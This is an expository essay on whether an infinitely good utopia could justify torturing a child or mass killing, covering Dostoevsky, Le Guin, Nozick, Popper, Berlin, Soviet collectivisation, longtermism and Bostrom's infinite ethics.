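Ivan also asks whether the people of the happy world would accept happiness founded on the child's blood and remain happy forever. Alyosha cannot believe they would. This is a fairly weak objection to the argument about utopia. Guilt might reduce the society's value from 1 unit a year to 0.1, but the total would still be infinite if the society lasted forever. The architect could also keep the child's death secret. The objection is serious only if happiness loses its value when people knowingly accept that a child was tortured for it.

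### A lost soul and a city

In *The Moral Philosopher and the Moral Life* (1891), the American philosopher William James imagines offering millions of people permanent happiness on condition that one "lost soul" far away leads a life of lonely torture. James thinks that we might want to seize the offer but would immediately feel how hideous it would be to enjoy happiness gained this way. His victim is not a child, and no one has to watch or carry out the torture, so his example lacks much of what makes Ivan's so painful, but he still expects it to revolt us.

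James used the example to make a point about psychology. Earlier philosophers had explained moral feelings by our associating things with pleasure and pain, but James thought this revulsion must have another source. A utopian could agree with him about where the feeling comes from and still call it a mistake. The utopian could also cite James's own claim, later in the address, that every desire creates an obligation in proportion to its strength. By that standard, the desires of millions would seem to outweigh those of one lost soul. A defender of James could count our revulsion among the desires, but it would have to outweigh the happiness of millions.

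Ursula K. Le Guin's short story *The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas* (1973) describes a city that already lives by this bargain. The people of Omelas live well, without kings, soldiers or slaves, while a child of nearly ten sits in its own filth in a locked basement room. Everyone knows about the child. If anyone cleaned, fed and comforted it, the city's happiness would end that day, and the terms forbid even a kind word. Young people are horrified when they first see the child. Most gradually accept its situation, partly by telling themselves it is too damaged to enjoy freedom. A few leave the city, each alone, and never come back.

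Alyosha's refusal would leave people as they are, but a rescuer in Omelas would ruin thousands of happy lives. In an afterword written in 2016, Le Guin explains that if someone rescued the child, everyone else would begin to suffer as hopelessly as the child does now. The people who walk away stop benefiting from the child's suffering but do not end it. Le Guin says that her story raises a question without answering it. The story also shows that refusing to take part in a wrong is different from preventing it, which is easy to miss in Ivan's example because Alyosha does both by saying no.

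### Why one person's loss is not another's gain

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick explains why it might be right to refuse to take part even when more people suffer as a result. He treats rights as constraints on what each of us may do in pursuit of any goal, including the goal of minimizing the total number of rights violations.

Thomson's *Some Ruminations on Rights* gives a standard example of the difference. A sheriff doesn't know who committed a murder, and a lynch mob will hang five people unless the sheriff frames one innocent person for it. Someone who wanted only to minimize violations would frame the one, but someone who accepts a constraint against framing innocent people would not, even though the mob will then kill five.

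Nozick defends constraints by comparing a society with a single person. When we go to the dentist, we accept a little pain now to prevent worse pain later, and the person who suffers is also the person who benefits. This is not true when a society accepts a loss to one member for the sake of a larger gain to the others, because there is no larger person called society who feels both the child's agony and the citizens' joy. The citizens' happiness does not compensate the child, who has no other life to live. Philosophers call this idea the separateness of persons.

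An essay in *Reading Nozick* (1981) replies that we can weigh one person's gains against another's losses without believing in a larger person. We need only think, as most people do, that it is better for ten people than for one to receive a benefit, and worse for ten than for one to suffer a harm. This seems right. The separateness of persons shows that utopia does not compensate the child, but a loss can be outweighed without being compensated. To rule out the trade, Nozick also needs the principle that no one may sacrifice a person for other people's ends without that person's consent.

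Nozick's example of the utility monster is meant to show how much we would have to accept without such a principle. The monster gains far more from any sacrifice than other people lose by it. Suppose each sacrifice takes 1 unit of happiness from us and gives the monster 100. If we had to maximize total happiness, we would all have to sacrifice ourselves to the monster. Each of these gains is finite, so maximizing total happiness can require terrible sacrifices even when nothing has infinite value.

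The utopia in Ivan's question plays the same role as the utility monster, but the people who benefit are more sympathetic. It is hard to imagine one creature whose happiness is worth more than a million human lives, so we may doubt our reactions to it. A utopia can reach the same total happiness with enough ordinary happy people, who do not have to be greedy or even know about the child.

### Thresholds and endless goods

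Many people want constraints to be strong but not unlimited. Rawling's *Deontology* defines a threshold constraint as one that forbids a kind of act only up to a certain threshold. For example, torturing one person might be wrong if it would save a thousand people but permissible if it would save a million. Nozick mentions that constraints might give way to prevent "catastrophic moral horror", but deliberately leaves the question open.

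Threshold constraints cannot rule out torturing Ivan's child for an infinite good. Suppose no one may torture a person unless at least a million others benefit greatly. A utopia that gives wonderful lives to a million new people in each generation meets this threshold in its first generation. If the threshold rises by a million for each additional victim, the same utopia justifies torturing a thousand people after a thousand generations, and eventually any finite number, because it never ends.

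We could make the threshold infinite, using the infinite numbers of different sizes that Ord uses. If a utopia worth 1 unit a year has a total value of ω, it falls below a threshold of ω². But a society whose yearly value grows as the square of its age would exceed that threshold, with a total value of about ω³/3. Only a constraint with no threshold would hold against every such society.

We could instead count only the horrors an act prevents and ignore the happiness it creates. Endless bliss would then never justify torturing the child. However, a perfect society would also prevent the wars and cruelties that would otherwise have continued. If the imperfect world would have lasted forever, the suffering prevented could be infinite and so exceed any finite threshold. If it would have ended, the answer depends on how much suffering it would have contained first.

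Nozick's comparison with a tool helps explain why thresholds offer so little protection. Someone might lend you a tool on condition that you use it in a certain way unless the gain from doing otherwise is large enough. That condition limits how you may use it, but it is still a tool. A threshold constraint treats a person in much the same way, as something that others may use if the gain is large enough.

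### Changing the values instead

Someone who believes that only the balance of good and bad matters can still refuse the trade by valuing the outcomes differently. The simplest way is to count the child's torture as infinitely bad, but the sum is then infinity minus infinity, which is undefined. Other children are also at risk of torture, and preventing something infinitely bad from happening to them is a strong reason to build a utopia. Nozick points out that giving every person infinite worth would not forbid sacrificing some people for others. The sacrifice would produce neither a net gain nor a net loss, so a theory that forbids only lowering the total would allow it.

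If value is bounded, the happy world can add only a limited amount of good. Suppose that N happy lives are together worth B × N/(N + B) units, where B is the upper limit. The first few lives are worth about 1 unit each. Suppose that torturing a child to death subtracts 50 units, and that 8 billion happy people already exist.

| Ceiling (units) | Value of the 8 billion lives | Most that a utopia could add | Does it justify one torture? |
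|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 999.999875 | 0.000125 | No |
| 1 trillion | about 7.9 billion | about 992 billion | Yes |

The higher ceiling would justify nearly 20 billion tortures. The lower ceiling rules out torturing the child, but only by making most happy lives almost worthless. If half of the 8 billion people had never lived, the total would be only about 0.000125 units lower, so one tortured child would be about 400,000 times as bad as the absence of four billion happy lives.

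Even the lower ceiling doesn't rule out the torture in every case. If no other happy people existed, a utopia could add almost 1,000 units, far more than the 50 that the torture subtracts. Whether Alyosha should accept would therefore depend on how many happy people lived on a distant planet that his decision could never affect. Barrington (2022) argues in *Deontological decision theory* that, given modest further assumptions, anyone who thinks that some amount of one good is better than any amount of another must let unaffected people influence how we compare outcomes. The view that sparing one child is better than any amount of happiness has this form.

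The ceiling would have to be below 50 units to protect the child whatever else the universe contains. But then one such torture would outweigh all the happiness that could ever exist. Our own world, in which adults have tortured many children, would be worse than no world. Ivan, who refuses a place in the perfect world, might accept this, but few others would.

### The people a refusal leaves to suffer

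An absolute constraint against torture protects the child without any calculation of the utopia's value, because no amount of value would make the torture permissible. But the constraint can leave other people unprotected. Cook (2017) writes in *Three Worries about Moderate Deontology* that the most common and forceful criticism of absolute constraints is that they allow catastrophes that only a violation could prevent.

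Ivan's own stories support the criticism. If there is no cruelty in the happy world, refusing to build it means parents and generals will go on tormenting children. Suppose 100 children a year suffer as Ivan's victims did. An architect who refuses to torture one child leaves 10,000 others to their torturers over the next century. A consequentialist, who judges acts by their results, will ask why the one child should matter more than any of the others. They are separate persons too, with only one life each, and no one will compensate them for their losses.

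The defender of constraints can answer that the one child matters no more than the 10,000, and that the difference lies in what the architect does. Going ahead would mean torturing the child and using that suffering as a means to other people's happiness, whereas an architect who refuses fails to save the 10,000 but does not torture or use them. The 10,000 have a complaint against their torturers, and perhaps against an architect who could have helped, but not the same complaint that the child would have.

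This answer is most convincing when the utopia would consist mainly of new people. If the architect refuses, those people never exist, so no one misses out on the happiness. The answer is much harder to accept when refusing means abandoning children who are already alive. Many people will feel that the constraint should give way to save enough children, if not 10,000 then 10 million. But a constraint that gives way at some finite number of children has a threshold, and an endless utopia that prevents enough suffering will pass it. We can be sure of protecting Ivan's child against every utopia only if we accept that saving other children, however many, would not justify the torture.

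Some consequentialists hope to avoid this choice by judging rules instead of single acts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics*, they claim that their view would not permit killing innocent people to bring about a better state of affairs. A rule against torturing children for a promised utopia would surely do more good than harm, because such promises are so unreliable. In Ivan's example, however, the promise is certain to come true. A rule with an exception for such cases would have even better results if people did not misuse the exception. Judging rules therefore gives no clear reason to refuse Ivan's offer, though it does give a good reason to distrust people who promise utopia.

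Nozick raises a different doubt about absolute constraints, which is that it may be wrong to sacrifice people for other people but permissible to sacrifice them for higher beings, as many people think we may sacrifice animals for ourselves. We have never met any higher beings, so our judgments about real cases fit this view as well as they fit an absolute constraint. Nozick imagines visitors from another planet who pass through fourteen stages of moral development beyond ours and conclude that they may sacrifice us. A utopian might say the same about the citizens of a perfect society. But the child would still have only one life, however wise these beings were, and the visitors cannot explain their reasoning to us.

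### When the wrong is only probable

Ivan's architect knows that the plan will wrong the child. In most decisions we know only that an act might wrong someone, so anyone who accepts an absolute constraint must say how large a chance is too large. Jackson and Smith (2006) used this problem to argue against absolute moral theories in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*.

Tarsney, in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists* (2018), lists several ways of applying a constraint against wronging people under uncertainty that fail. If we may act only when we are certain of wronging no one, we may do almost nothing. If we may act whenever there is some chance that we are wronging no one, the constraint forbids almost nothing. If we may act whenever we are in fact wronging no one, we often cannot tell what we may do. Giving each wrong a value of minus infinity also fails, because tiny chances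 of a wrong then cause the same trouble as tiny chances of heaven in Pascal's wager.

A more promising answer is to set a limit on the risk, but any limit seems arbitrary. It is hard to see why a 27% chance of wronging someone should be acceptable and a 28% chance forbidden. Tarsney derives a limit from the principle of stochastic dominance. One option dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some level. Tarsney's example is a person who may have promised to help a friend paint her house and would rather go to a game, but the reasoning also applies to a utopia.

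Suppose a plan is certain to produce a utopia but has a 50% chance of wronging someone. An absolutist might rank the possible results in this order, from best to worst: keeping a duty, getting the utopia without wronging anyone, getting no utopia when no duty was at stake, and breaking a duty.

| Chance of a result at least this good | Refrain | Go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a duty | 50% | 0% |
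| Utopia without wronging anyone | 50% | 50% |
| No utopia, no duty at stake | 100% | 50% |
| Breaking a duty | 100% | 100% |

Refraining is at least as good in every row and better in two, so it dominates. If the chance of wronging someone is 49%, going ahead has a 51% chance of a result at least as good as the utopia, compared with 49% for refraining. Neither option then dominates the other. The size of the good makes no difference because dominance depends only on how the results are ranked, and an infinitely good utopia ranks in the same place as a merely pleasant one. But the argument requires the absolutist to rank keeping a duty above the utopia, which a utopian will dispute.

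A 50% limit is also very lax. Tarsney admits that a judge should worry about a 49% chance of punishing an innocent person, and he offers dominance only as a minimum requirement, which leaves room for stricter ones. The laxity is especially serious when the good is infinite. If the architect should simply weigh good against bad below the limit, he is forbidden to torture a child for utopia but might be required to take a 49% risk of doing so.

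Even a strict limit on risk runs into a problem when acts are combined, which Jackson and Smith illustrate with two skiers. Each skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and you can save each group only by shooting its skier. Under your moral theory, you should kill deliberate attackers to save their victims, but you must never kill people who endanger others by accident. Suppose the limit on the risk of killing an innocent person is 10%, and each skier has an independent 9% chance of being innocent. You may then shoot either skier. But if you shoot both, the chance of killing at least one innocent person is 1 − 0.91², or about 17%, which is over the limit.

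Huemer's *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (2010) lists this as one of three dangers for theories that give some reasons absolute priority over others. Such theories may become irrelevant to real decisions, become absurdly demanding, or permit each of two acts while forbidding the pair. Tarsney tries to avoid the last problem by judging each choice separately, so that shooting both skiers is permissible if shooting each one is. He admits the strange consequence that you may not shoot both with one bullet if that is the only way to shoot them, but you may if you could also have shot them separately.

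The constraint loses much of its protection if the builders of a utopia judge each choice separately. If their plan has 1,000 steps, each with an independent 0.1% chance of leading them to torture an innocent person, then every step is far below the 10% limit and the constraint permits them all. But the chance that the builders will have tortured someone passes 10% at the 106th step and reaches about 63% by the last.

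## Revolution: the perfect society as a reason for mass killing

Ivan's architect knows that one death will produce a happy world. Revolutionaries have never had that assurance, yet some of them have killed enormous numbers of people for the sake of a perfect society. Several writers blame the hope itself, because they think people who believe in a perfect future will accept any number of deaths to reach it.

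The hope for a perfect society might lead to mass killing in more than one way, and a remedy for one may not address the others. A limit on how much value an outcome can have would help if the problem is that an infinite good outweighs every cost, but not if a government silences its critics because its plan will take fifty years.

### Herzen and the receding goal

The Russian writer Alexander Herzen saw the revolution of 1848 fail in Paris, where a republican government turned its troops on the workers. In *From the Other Shore* (1850), his book about that failure, a young romantic who thinks history is moving towards a goal argues with an older sceptic. *Alexander Herzen’s radical liberalism* (2022) reprints a passage in which the older man asks who, in that case, people are working for. He compares the living to caryatids, carved figures used as columns, holding up a floor on which others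 will one day dance. Progress is infinite, he says, so there is always as much of the road ahead as there was at the start, and "an end that is infinitely remote is not an end" but a trap. He thinks a real end has to be nearer, and should at the very least be the labourer's wage or pleasure in the work.

Suppose a generation has 100 units of good that it can either enjoy or pass on, and that the stock doubles whenever a generation passes it on. Passing it on always looks better, because the next generation will have twice as much. But if every generation reasons this way, no one ever enjoys any of it.

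This objection applies only to a utopia that keeps being postponed. If a utopia will begin in fifty years and then last forever, its planners can say which generation will be the first to live in it. The Soviet Union kept moving the date. Lenin told a congress of young communists in 1920 that those who were then fifteen would see a communist society. In 1961, when those people were in their fifties, the Communist Party adopted a programme that promised to have largely built communism by 1980.

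Berlin made Herzen famous in the English-speaking world as a defender of the living against such promises. *The Invisible Future* (2025), an essay on a personal blog, objects that the character who pities the caryatids also calmly expects a revolution in which the innocent and the guilty will die together. He even explains his calm with the same idea, that each generation is complete in itself and so does not need to gain anything from the world that replaces it. Elsewhere in the book, Herzen praises Columbus for sailing without knowing where he would land, and asks whether people are ready to sacrifice contemporary civilization for a house that others will finish long after their deaths.

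Scholars disagree about how much of this Herzen believed. Togawa's Japanese-language study of the book, *ゲルツェンの『向う岸から』について*, warns against treating the older man as Herzen himself. Kelly (1980), in *The Destruction of Idols*, finds that Herzen laid the foundations of a utopian peasant socialism, but that his most important political writings attack utopian thinking. The argument about the trap is just as good whoever is speaking. But the older man's calm shows that believing each generation to be an end in itself does not protect anyone, because he holds that belief without any constraint against destroying a generation.

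### Popper on blueprints

In *Utopia and Violence* (1947), the philosopher Karl Popper argues that a plausible-sounding view of rational politics leads to violence. If an action is rational only when it serves some end, then rational politics seems to require that we first decide on our ultimate end, the ideal state, and then plan how to reach it. Popper calls this view Utopianism.

1. Science can tell us how to reach an end, but it cannot choose between ultimate ends, and rational argument cannot always settle the choice either.
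2. People with different ideals therefore disagree much as followers of different religions do. A planner who cannot win over his rivals has to crush them.
3. The road to the ideal state is long, so the aim must stay the same for many years. If it changes on the way, the steps already taken may turn out to have led in the wrong direction.
4. People's ideas change during a social upheaval. To keep the aim fixed, the planners have to suppress criticism and, as far as they can, the memory of other ideals.

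None of these steps requires a utopia to have infinite value. A plan for a merely good society would create the same pressure if it took fifty years and allowed no change of course. Treating a utopia's value as finite therefore does not remove the danger Popper describes. Letting people revise the plan would reduce that danger, and a utopian who cared more about reaching a good society than about a particular design could accept revisions.

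Popper recommends working against concrete evils instead of towards an abstract good. He thinks a government should guarantee a minimum income or build hospitals, and leave happiness to private effort. People who will never agree about the ideal society, he thinks, can often agree that a famine or an epidemic is intolerable, because the victims are there to describe it. He also says that no generation may be sacrificed for later ones, however happy or numerous they would be. He points out that the same principle would justify sacrificing each later generation for the next, which is the trap Herzen described.

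Popper's alternative to utopianism is less convincing than his criticism of it. American slaveholders did not agree that slavery was an intolerable evil, and it ended only after a war that killed more than 600,000 soldiers. Popper's rule that we should never balance one person's misery against another's happiness would, taken literally, forbid a street festival whose noise made one neighbour miserable. The rule also doesn't forbid balancing misery against misery, so a utopian can still argue that the misery a revolution causes is outweighed by the misery it will prevent. A movement that promises to end hunger and war forever can present itself as fighting the most concrete evils there are.

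### Berlin on values that conflict

Berlin attacked the goal of a perfect society itself. In his essay "The Pursuit of the Ideal" (1988), quoted at length in a review in The New York Review of Books, he says he believed as a student that every genuine question has only one true answer, that there is a reliable way to find it, and that the true answers are all compatible. On this view, anyone who knew all the answers about how to live would know what a perfect society was like.

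Reading Machiavelli shook this belief. Machiavelli wanted to restore something like the Roman Republic, which needed proud and warlike citizens. He saw that people who lived by the Christian virtues of humility and acceptance of suffering could not sustain such a state. He said that the two ways of life could not be combined and left his readers to choose between them, without saying that the Christian virtues were false. Berlin concluded that even the highest values can conflict.

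On this view, now called value pluralism, there are many genuine values, they sometimes exclude one another, and no master value settles every conflict. Berlin's example is that complete liberty for wolves means death for lambs. A society can have a good deal of both liberty and protection for the weak, but it can't have both in full. A society that fully realized every value would therefore be impossible in principle, however much knowledge or power its founders had.

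A society could have infinite value without being perfect, though. The utopian's argument requires only that the society stay good forever, and it could do so even if some of its citizens had slightly less liberty than they would like.

Pluralism is a stronger objection to the infinite-value argument if the values have no common measure. We then cannot combine a society's freedom, mercy and beauty into a single value for each year, so it makes no sense to claim that the total is infinite. But we also cannot calculate that a massacre would do more harm than a modest reform would do good. Even without a common measure, one society can be freer, kinder and more beautiful than another, so a utopian could still say that theirs would be better in every respect forever. The pluralist therefore needs a further reason not to kill for utopia.

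Berlin wrote that Lenin, Trotsky and Mao believed no sacrifice was too great for an ideal society. He argued that people who also believe they alone know the way will not let anyone else choose. His practical objection was that the sacrifice is certain but the ideal never arrives: "The eggs are broken, and the habit of breaking them grows." He did not rule out revolution in desperate circumstances, but he thought its results were rarely what anyone expected and that our first public duty was to avoid extreme suffering.

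This is good advice when the goods are finite, because a certain loss of a million lives can outweigh an unlikely gain. It does not answer someone who accepts the second version of the argument, in which even an unlikely utopia has infinite expected value. Berlin's two objections therefore depend on each other. If pluralism convinces us that a society can only be better or worse, and never the final answer, we have less reason to think that any future justifies unlimited sacrifice.

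Pluralism also has a mixed record. Berlin credited the eighteenth-century German writer Johann Gottfried Herder with beginning the modern attack on utopia. Herder held that each people should develop its own culture. The review instead treats his cult of the people, based on soil and language, as a new utopia. In its account, Herder's later followers dropped his tolerance, and the history of this utopia ended in Nazism.

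### Pinker on the enemies of utopia

Pinker's *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), a history of violence, includes utopian ideology among the causes of genocide. He begins with the philosophers' example of a runaway trolley, which most people would divert from a track where it will kill five people to one where it will kill only one. If diverting it saved infinitely many future people, Pinker says, a few million deaths could seem acceptable. He attributes this reasoning about utopia to perpetrators of genocide and does not endorse it.

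Pinker adds that a blueprint for a perfect society has room only for certain kinds of people. Traders do not fit into a society of communal sharing, nor freethinkers into one founded on piety, so a planner may decide to leave them out. People who actively resist are in even more danger. Arnold Kling, in *Steven Pinker on Utopian Ideologies*, quotes Pinker's remark that they are "the only thing standing in the way of an infinitely good world". Pinker leaves the reader to work out how evil that makes them.

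Suppose a utopia is worth ω, one of Ord's infinite numbers, and a farmer reduces the chance of reaching it by one in a billion when he hides a sack of grain from the revolutionary government. The expected loss is ω/1,000,000,000, which is still infinite, so by this measure the farmer does infinitely more harm than an ordinary murderer.

But someone can make utopia less likely without being evil. If the farmer's baby cries all night and an exhausted official makes a mistake the next day, the baby may reduce the chance of utopia by as much as the farmer does. Someone who cared only about results would have no reason to hate either of them, and would leave the farmer alone if killing him would turn the village against the revolution. Infinite value raises the stakes, but to hate the farmer as a monster, the official also has to believe that he acts out of malice, or that he belongs to a class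 or race that is hostile by nature.

The political scientist Barbara Harff, whose work Pinker uses, compared 126 civil wars and government collapses that began between 1955 and 1997. They were about two and a half times as likely to lead to genocide or mass political killing when the rulers held what she calls an exclusionary ideology, one whose overriding purpose justifies persecuting some category of people. Her examples include Marxism, militant anticommunism and some kinds of nationalism. Autocratic rule and earlier genocides also raised the risk. Her results support Pinker's point about enemies better than his point about infinite goods, since a militant anticommunist may only want to keep society as it is.

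### When failure is no reason to stop

Failure should count against a plan. Suppose a movement gives its plan a 50% chance of being sound. A sound plan has a 90% chance of producing the utopia in each decade it is tried, an unsound plan never works, and each decade of trying costs 1 million units. By Bayes' rule, one failed decade lowers the probability that the plan is sound from 1/2 to 1/11. After six failed decades, the probability is about one in a million.

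If the utopia is worth 10 million units, the first attempt has an expected gain of 4.5 million units, which is enough to justify it. A second attempt has an expected gain of only about 820,000 units, so the movement should give up after one failure. If the utopia is infinitely good, the expected gain is infinite every time, and a seventh decade is as justified as the first. By this reasoning, the movement has no reason to stop even if it learns from its failures and admits that it will almost certainly fail again.

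This calculation does not explain why movements that kill for a utopia often become more violent after a failure. One cause may be the feeling that if the movement gives up, the people who have already died will have died for nothing. Economists call this the sunk cost fallacy, because no later success can bring those people back. Another cause is the belief that the plan was sound but enemies sabotaged it. A movement that believes this never lowers its credence below 1/2, and it takes every failure as evidence that it has not yet removed enough enemies.

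### Soviet collectivisation

In *Two Concepts of Liberty*, Berlin warned that ideas can gain an "irresistible power over multitudes" when people trained to criticize them neglect them. Whether a particular idea caused a particular mass killing is a historical question. The collectivisation of Soviet farming is a good test case because the leaders believed in a perfect future and historians have read many of their private papers.

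From late 1929, Stalin's government forced peasants to give up their farms and join collective ones. It deported about 1.8 million people in 1930 and 1931 as kulaks, a label for better-off peasants that officials also applied to many who merely resisted. It took grain to feed the cities and to sell abroad, and kept exporting it after the poor harvests of 1931 and 1932, while people in the countryside starved.

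Robert Conquest's *The Harvest of Sorrow* (1986) estimated that about 7 million people died in the famine. R. W. Davies and Stephen Wheatcroft, who had access to archives closed to Conquest, estimated 5.5 to 6.5 million in *The Years of Hunger* (2004). Demographers put the deaths in Ukraine at about 3.9 million. Sarah Cameron's *The Hungry Steppe* (2018) put the deaths in Kazakhstan at about 1.5 million, including more than a third of all Kazakhs.

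Stalin gave several justifications over these years:

- In 1928 he told the party's Central Committee that the peasants would have to pay something like a tribute to finance industry.
- In December 1929 he announced the liquidation of the kulaks as a class. They could not join the collective farms, he said, because a kulak was a sworn enemy of the movement.
- In February 1931 he said that the country was fifty or a hundred years behind the advanced countries and had ten years to catch up or go under.
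- In January 1933, with the famine near its worst, he said that classes would disappear through a fiercer class struggle, and that the state would wither away only after its power had grown as strong as possible.

Stalin's 1933 speech is the clearest link between the utopia and the violence. In it, he used the perfect future that Marxists expected, a society without classes or a state, to explain why the government needed to become harsher. That spring, the novelist Mikhail Sholokhov wrote to him that officials were torturing peasants to find hidden grain. Stalin sent some food to the district, but replied that the peasants there had been waging a quiet war against Soviet power. He thus treated starving people as saboteurs and blamed them for the failure of his own policy.

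As a young activist, Lev Kopelev helped to seize grain from Ukrainian villages. Decades later, after he had rejected communism, he wrote that his goal had been its worldwide triumph, and that "for the sake of that goal everything was permissible", including the destruction of millions of people who stood in the way. Hindsight may have sharpened his account, but it is very close to the reasoning that Berlin and Pinker describe.

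### Rival explanations of the famine

Fear of war is one rival explanation. Stalin's 1931 warning was about survival, and Japan's invasion of Manchuria later that year gave his government a reason to stockpile grain. Davies and Wheatcroft put much of the blame on the decision to industrialize a peasant country very quickly, along with bad weather and mistaken farming policies. They do not think Stalin set out to starve the peasants. A government with no utopian beliefs might also have taken too much grain if it expected an invasion.

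Stalin also wanted control. Peasants who owned their grain could refuse to sell it at the state's price, as many did in 1927 and 1928, but the state could take grain directly from a collective farm. Within the party, Nikolai Bukharin opposed forced collectivisation and wanted to go on trading with the peasants. His defeat in 1929 left Stalin without a serious rival.

Other historians stress nationality. Conquest presented the famine as an attack on Ukraine as well as on the peasantry. He later told Davies and Wheatcroft that he did not believe Stalin had caused it on purpose, but that Stalin could have prevented it but put other Soviet interests first. In *The Affirmative Action Empire* (2001), Terry Martin argued that by late 1932 Stalin had come to blame Ukrainian nationalism for Ukraine's failure to deliver grain. Anne Applebaum's *Red Famine* (2017) describes the measures that followed,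 including cutting off trade to villages that missed their quotas and stopping hungry peasants from leaving Ukraine. The disagreement affects how we should classify the deaths. Pinker's *Frequently Asked Questions about The Better Angels of Our Nature* counts deliberate famines as violence, but a famine that a government fails to foresee would not be violence in the same sense.

The hope of a perfect society was not enough to cause the famine, because the party had the same goal from 1921 to 1928, when it let peasants farm and trade for themselves. Bukharin also wanted a communist society, and he opposed taking grain by force.

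The policy is much harder to explain without the goal. Fear of war might lead a government to seize grain, and suspicion of Ukrainians might make it harsher in Ukraine, but neither is a reason to abolish private farming from the Polish border to the Pacific. The leaders did that because they thought private farming would keep bringing capitalism back. Stalin's private letters are full of the same class enemies as his speeches, so the ideology is difficult to dismiss as a cover for something else. Most plausibly, belief in a classless future explains why the party attacked the peasants' whole way of life, while war, power and nationality explain much about when it did so and who suffered most.

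This reasoning did not require the utopia to be infinitely good. Kopelev's "everything" suggests a goal without limit, but Stalin spoke of tribute and of catching up in ten years, which are large but finite aims. Someone who expected communism to improve the lives of the Soviet Union's roughly 160 million people, and of their children, could have added up those finite benefits and concluded that they outweighed 7 million deaths. Capping the value assigned to the utopia would have protected the peasants only if the cap had been very low.

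### The charge against longtermism

The philosopher Émile Torres, a former longtermist, believes a present-day movement is repeating the pattern. Longtermism is the view that shaping the far future is a leading moral priority, mainly because far more people may live then than are alive now. Torres and Timnit Gebru, a researcher in AI ethics, coined the term TESCREAL for a group of seven beliefs, including longtermism, that are popular in Silicon Valley. Torres describes these beliefs as a secular religion whose followers hope to build heaven themselves, and asks what could be "off the table" if ends justify means and the end is paradise. According to Torres, longtermism holds that the worst thing about human extinction would be the loss of trillions of future lives, so we should protect those lives even if that means neglecting or harming people alive today.

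Ozy Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, replies that Torres confuses thought experiments with plans. Moral philosophers discuss repugnant cases all the time to test principles, and almost no one acts on the results. Longtermists do debate whether one should kill four people to reduce the risk of extinction by a minute amount, but they generally treat a yes as a paradox to escape. Most people who devote their careers to the dangers of artificial intelligence think the danger is likely and close, not a one-in-a-billion chance. Other defenders complain that Torres quotes selectively. For example, Torres cites Bostrom's ranking of reducing existential risk as priorities one to four, but leaves out that Bostrom was describing what follows for standard utilitarians.

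Brennan also points out that large longtermist funders divide their money between people alive now and people in the future, and that much of what helps one group, such as preventing wars and pandemics, also helps the other. Torres has called for an end to economic growth and for slowing or halting technological innovation, which Brennan says would demand great sacrifices. For most of history, only about half of children lived to fifteen, compared with 96% today, and Brennan credits technology and growth with the improvement.

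This reply shows that Torres has no safe alternative to offer, but it does not show that longtermist reasoning has a limit. Brennan concedes that it is hard to find a principled place for "getting off the crazy train", the longtermist phrase for abandoning an argument when it leads to a monstrous conclusion. The best reason Brennan gives for getting off is that human judgment is fallible. Someone who becomes convinced that a genocide would save humanity is far more likely to be wrong than right.

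The chance that revolutionaries are wrong is a strong objection to mass killing when the stakes are finite. If they are right only once in a million times that killing will bring about a perfect society, they will almost always commit genocide for nothing. With an infinite future at stake, however, one chance in a million is enough to outweigh the deaths. The objection then works only if mistaken genocides also make a good future less likely, for instance by causing wars or bringing murderers to power. They probably would, but this makes the case against genocide depend on a guess about the far future, and most people are much surer that genocide is wrong than they are of any such guess.

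Longtermists have a better answer to Popper. Many say they have no blueprint and only want to prevent extinction and permanent tyranny, so that later generations can decide what a good society is. Ord has suggested that humanity should reflect for a long time before making any irreversible choice. People with no fixed design have less reason to silence those who prefer another one. However, the same argument can be made with a catastrophe to avoid in place of a utopia. A reader of Kling's post pointed out that if anything is permissible for the sake of heaven, so is anything that slightly improves the chance of avoiding hell. Anyone who increases the risk of extinction then stands in the way of the whole future, like the farmer with the sack of grain.

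Some longtermists have written about moral constraints. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill argue that when the stakes are very high we ought to do roughly what is best for the far future, but they limit this claim to choices that involve no serious constraint. Their argument therefore does not license killing, though it leaves open whether a constraint would hold if breaking it could save the future. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord tells people who work on existential risk never to give in to the temptation to do whatever it takes, because one person who acts without integrity could damage the whole cause. That is good advice, but his reason depends on consequences and would not apply to someone sure of never being found out.

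The cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, who gave large sums to longtermist projects, was already committing fraud while such warnings were circulating. A jury convicted him in 2023. He belonged to the wider effective altruism movement, and Brennan notes that effective altruists universally condemned the fraud and that every large movement includes some people who do terrible things. Bankman-Fried's motives are still disputed, so the case is weak evidence that longtermism leads to crime, but it does show that a movement's published principles may not restrain a member who has money and power.

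Longtermists have nothing like the Soviet state's police or its official class of enemies, and their critics publish freely, so comparing the movement today to Stalin is misleading. But the Bolsheviks of 1910 had no police either. They were a small party whose leaders spent much of their time writing articles in exile. Longtermists' good conduct without power is therefore poor evidence of how a government would act on their calculations.

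## Bostrom's example: a million species destroyed for a slight chance of infinite good

Pascal's gambler and the revolutionary both treat an infinite good as something still to be won. In *Infinite Ethics*, Bostrom considers the possibility that the universe already contains one. Cosmological evidence suggests that space probably goes on forever, with galaxies throughout. If so, there are infinitely many planets, with infinitely many happy people and infinitely many miserable ones. This seems to remove the reason to build a utopia, and also the reason not to commit genocide. One rule Bostrom considers for restoring the reason against genocide would have us destroy a million species for almost no chance of achieving an infinite good.

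### Why no act seems to matter

Bostrom calls a world canonically infinite if it contains infinitely many good things and infinitely many bad things, each of at least some minimum size. Without that minimum, infinitely many goods, each smaller than the last, could add up to a finite total.

As far as we know, people and governments can help or harm only a finite number of people. In standard arithmetic, a finite change does not change an infinite total. A canonically infinite world therefore contains the same infinite amount of good, and the same infinite amount of bad, whether we end a famine or cause one. If our only aim is to make the total as good as possible, we have no reason to choose one act over another. Bostrom calls this infinitarian paralysis. He thinks we should reject any theory that cannot avoid it, because even the most hardened utilitarian would not accept that causing another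 holocaust is no worse than preventing one.

The net value of a canonically infinite world is infinity minus infinity, which is undefined. The expected value of every act is therefore undefined even for someone who thinks there is only a 1% chance of living in such a world.

Caring about average happiness does not help either, since a finite number of people cannot change an average over infinitely many. Giving extra weight to the worst off fails in the same way. People who accept moral constraints could still say that murder is wrong, but they lose any reason for helping strangers that depends on adding to the world's total well-being.

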